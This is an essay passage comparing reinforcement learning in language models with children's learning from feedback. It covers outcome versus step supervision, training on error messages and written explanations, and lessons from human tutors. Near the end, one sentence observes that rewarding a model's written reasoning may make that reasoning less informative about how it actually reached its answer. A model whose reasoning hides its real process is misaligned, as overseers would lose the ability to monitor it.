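Karpathy mainly criticizes reinforcement learning for ignoring how a solution came about. A model might make a hundred attempts at a problem and get three right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns before the model recovered. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". People don't make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and after solving it they think about which parts went well. Karpathy concludes that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual work, only for simpler skills such as throwing.

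A model graded only on its final answer gets little information from each attempt. A result of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit, as much as a coin toss. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. That one result can cover a long attempt. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens per competition problem.

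But the complaint about wrong turns leaves out the failed attempts, which also affect training. In the earlier example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, each correct attempt scored +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose some kind of wrong turn appears in 40% of the correct attempts and 60% of the failures. Its average score over all attempts is then

0.25 × 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.58 ≈ −0.09

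so training makes it rarer. If the wrong turn were equally common in both, the rewards and penalties would cancel out. This takes enough attempts for the averages to be reliable. A model can make them, but the children in Fyfe's experiments had 12 practice problems.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how many more examples a learner needs without step feedback. For a chain of *n* steps, the ratio is roughly *n* / ln *n*, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. If the same ratio held for children, 12 problems of 20 steps each with step feedback would be worth about 80 without it. That is far more than a seven-year-old will sit through, but a developer can often pay for the extra computing.

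The estimate is compatible with the theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which allows the gap to grow as a power of the number of steps. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, says more strongly that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision. That is misleading if a twentyfold gap matters.

Software can also return a model to the middle of a solution and let it try again with no memory of its first attempt, which is impossible with a human student. *VinePPO* uses such restarts to work out how much credit each step deserves. It beat the standard methods on two sets of mathematics problems, in as little as a third of the time.

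The best reply to Karpathy is a blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and gets information from every token. Most of that information has little to do with solving a given kind of problem. A reward carries very little information, but all of it is about success. That would explain why models can improve noticeably within ten rounds of updates. The post adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though the model then gets a signal at every token.

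Rewards work this well only when the model can already almost do the task, so that a small change is enough. Nobody could teach a model English from scratch by telling it only "right" or "wrong". The post describes itself as speculative, but it fits the results better than the information argument alone, which implies that progress would be very slow.

Karpathy doesn't deny that the method works, and told Patel that everything before it was worse. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the following April, Karpathy credited rewards that software can check with "dramatic strides" in programming. So the dispute is mostly about whether people learn in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that people do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks, but more cleverly. The only evidence offered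 is that this assumption helps Mowshowitz predict what people will do, which isn't enough to settle the question.

### Understanding a correction and being adjusted by a number

Suppose a child writes 17 in the blank in 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __, and the teacher explains that both sides must have the same total. The child can use the explanation at once, apply it to other equations, ask what it means, or disagree with it.

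A model that gets a reward of 0 for the same answer can do none of this, because it never sees the reward. The number goes into a calculation that slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of stored values that determine its probabilities. The next attempt may be better, but the model is never told why 17 was wrong. Process supervision doesn't change this because, as Tayal and colleagues point out, it keeps only the annotator's score for each step, not the words.

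Models can use feedback in words when it is in the prompt. A model told that step 3 should divide by 2, not 4, will often fix its solution immediately. But its weights don't change, so the correction has no effect on the next conversation. A single remark can help a child both fix the current problem and remember the correction later, while developers need a separate procedure to make a correction last in a model.

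### Training on feedback in words

Karpathy said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent of a person's review of their own work, but that papers trying to add one were beginning to appear. Several groups have since done this successfully, at least in models of modest size.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the error messages that programs produce anyway, such as "division by zero" with a line number. The model writes a program, and the software runs it. The same model then goes over its own program again with the error message in the prompt, and each token gets a score:

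*A*ₜ = log(probability of token *t* with the feedback / probability without it)

In the paper's illustration, the model had to list the numbers up to *n* and wrote code that included *n*. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the faulty "+ 1" a probability of 80% before seeing the feedback and 10% after. Its score is then log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1. A token whose probability doesn't change gets a score of 0. The method therefore turns one sentence about the result into a separate score for every token, without anyone labelling steps.

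On 131 recent programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with ordinary rewards. It matched the final result of ordinary rewards with a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into a single number for each attempt, the method worked less well but still beat ordinary rewards. Part of the benefit therefore came from what the messages contained, not from judging smaller units. Few of the human studies separate these two effects as clearly.

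*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise produce only after written feedback. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, the most direct test of explanations against corrections, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on two tasks. In WebShop, a model searches a simulated online store and has to buy an item that meets every requirement in a request, including the price limit. In the other, it serves customers of an airline or a shop while following company rules.

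The models attempted each training task 16 times. An expert model with access to information such as reference solutions and scoring criteria then judged every action. For each wrong action, it explained the mistake and wrote a corrected action. Zeng and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on the corrections, the explanations or both, and then tested the copies on new tasks without the expert. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed.

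| Task and model | Untrained | Explanation only | Correction, mistake shown | Correction, mistake removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers: Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| Customers: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Customers: Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Customers: Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
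| WebShop: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| WebShop: Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 58.9 |

Training on explanations alone worked better than training on corrections alone in every row, even though the models trained on explanations never practised the right action at the points where they had gone wrong. When the mistake stayed visible in both conditions, the average advantage was 5.0 percentage points, or 3.1 without the last row.

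The advantage may have other causes. An explanation is usually longer than a corrected click, so it gives the model more text to learn from. It can also reveal the right action, for example by mentioning that the chosen shirt costs too much. Still, the advantage appears in all eight rows, which is fairly strong evidence that the reason for an error is worth training on.

Anderson's group found less benefit in people. The LISP tutor's explanations helped students during practice but not on later tests. But these students had enough exercises to catch up without explanations, whereas Zeng's models learned from a fixed set of attempts and had plenty of room to improve.

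Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models to imitate the expert's complete solutions, which is closer to studying worked examples. On WebShop, the models then completed only 15% to 19% of tasks, fewer than before training, because they copied the expert's searching and kept looking at new items without buying one. With customers, imitation worked about as well as training on explanations, slightly better for two models and worse for the third.

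### Working memory and long context

In Fyfe's 2014 study, even brief feedback on the method seemed to overload children with weaker working memory. Cognitive load theory is built on the limits of working memory. Karpathy likens working memory to a model's context, which is all the text it can currently refer to, but a context can hold far more. People hold about five new items in mind, while R1's reasoning could run to 32,000 tokens.

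A model may have room for feedback but be unable to use it. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method's advantage over ordinary rewards shrank in smaller models and reversed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This resembles the result for the children, but a small model can easily hold a short error message. More likely, it can't work out what the message implies for its program.

Extra text can also do harm even when the model has plenty of room for it. When Hübotter and colleagues added the model's own failed program to the prompt, alongside the error message and a correct solution, accuracy after training fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. The model tended to stick to its old program when the prompt included it, and reproduced the original result three times as often. A teacher might recognise this from students who can't let go of a first idea, even when their memory isn't overloaded.

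### Forgetting

Researchers test students days or weeks after a lesson because people forget, and because performance with help can be misleading. Only the second reason applies to a trained model. Its weights don't change with time, so without further training it should do equally well a month later. The model can refer exactly to corrections made in a conversation while the conversation lasts, but it loses them afterward unless software saves them.

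Karpathy compares what a model knows from its weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. According to Patel, one version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token of training text, but uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. These figures compare storage space, not useful knowledge, but they may help explain why a model can quote a chapter in its prompt and only roughly summarise one from its training.

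Learning one skill changes a model's weights and can make it worse at others, whereas a student wouldn't normally become a worse writer by practising programming for an afternoon. Hübotter and colleagues tested their programming models on four other measures, including general knowledge and creative writing. The average score fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after training with error messages and 41.8 after training with ordinary rewards. These losses are small, but the creative writing score dropped from 13.7 to about 11 with both methods.

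The benefits of delayed feedback are unlikely to carry over directly to models. A delay gives people time to forget, or to find their own mistakes. Waiting four days to calculate a model's update would change nothing if training paused in the meantime. If training continued, the reward would apply to an attempt by an outdated version of the model, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes training on such attempts as highly damaging.

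### What human tutors notice

VanLehn's chapter on tutors is also relevant to the people who label a model's steps. In one study, tutors responded to 95% of the errors that students didn't immediately catch themselves. But tutors are poor at finding out why a student went wrong. They rarely ask questions that would reveal a misconception, and when researchers gave them detailed diagnoses, they typically didn't change their teaching or become more effective. They did become more effective when they knew which correct ideas a student still lacked. Most tutors teach the right method again, and that seems to be enough for most students.

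Tutors are bad at identifying the mistaken idea behind a student's error. This suggests that developers should instead ask human labellers where a solution first goes wrong, as Uesato and colleagues did, and perhaps what a correct step would have been. Labellers also need a form that makes them choose "right" or "wrong", because a model could easily miss the pauses and tactful questions that tutors use to hint at errors.

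The explanations that helped Zeng's models identified the rule or requirement that an action had broken, rather than offering a diagnosis of this difficult kind. A person who knows the task can do the same. When the expert model had to judge without the reference solutions and scoring criteria, the success rate of the models it taught fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake made less difference. If the same is true of people, a reference solution will help labellers more than longer instructions.

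People may be less reliable at judging models than at judging students, even with a reference solution. Tutors see the same mistakes year after year, while Uesato's raters often disagreed about a model's solutions to primary-school problems. Labellers also see only the written reasoning, and rewarding that reasoning may make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

VanLehn advises designers of teachable machines to have people point out errors and have the machine look for the cause, for example by inventing its own test cases. Few students do this without prompting, but a model can easily try a hundred variations of a step.
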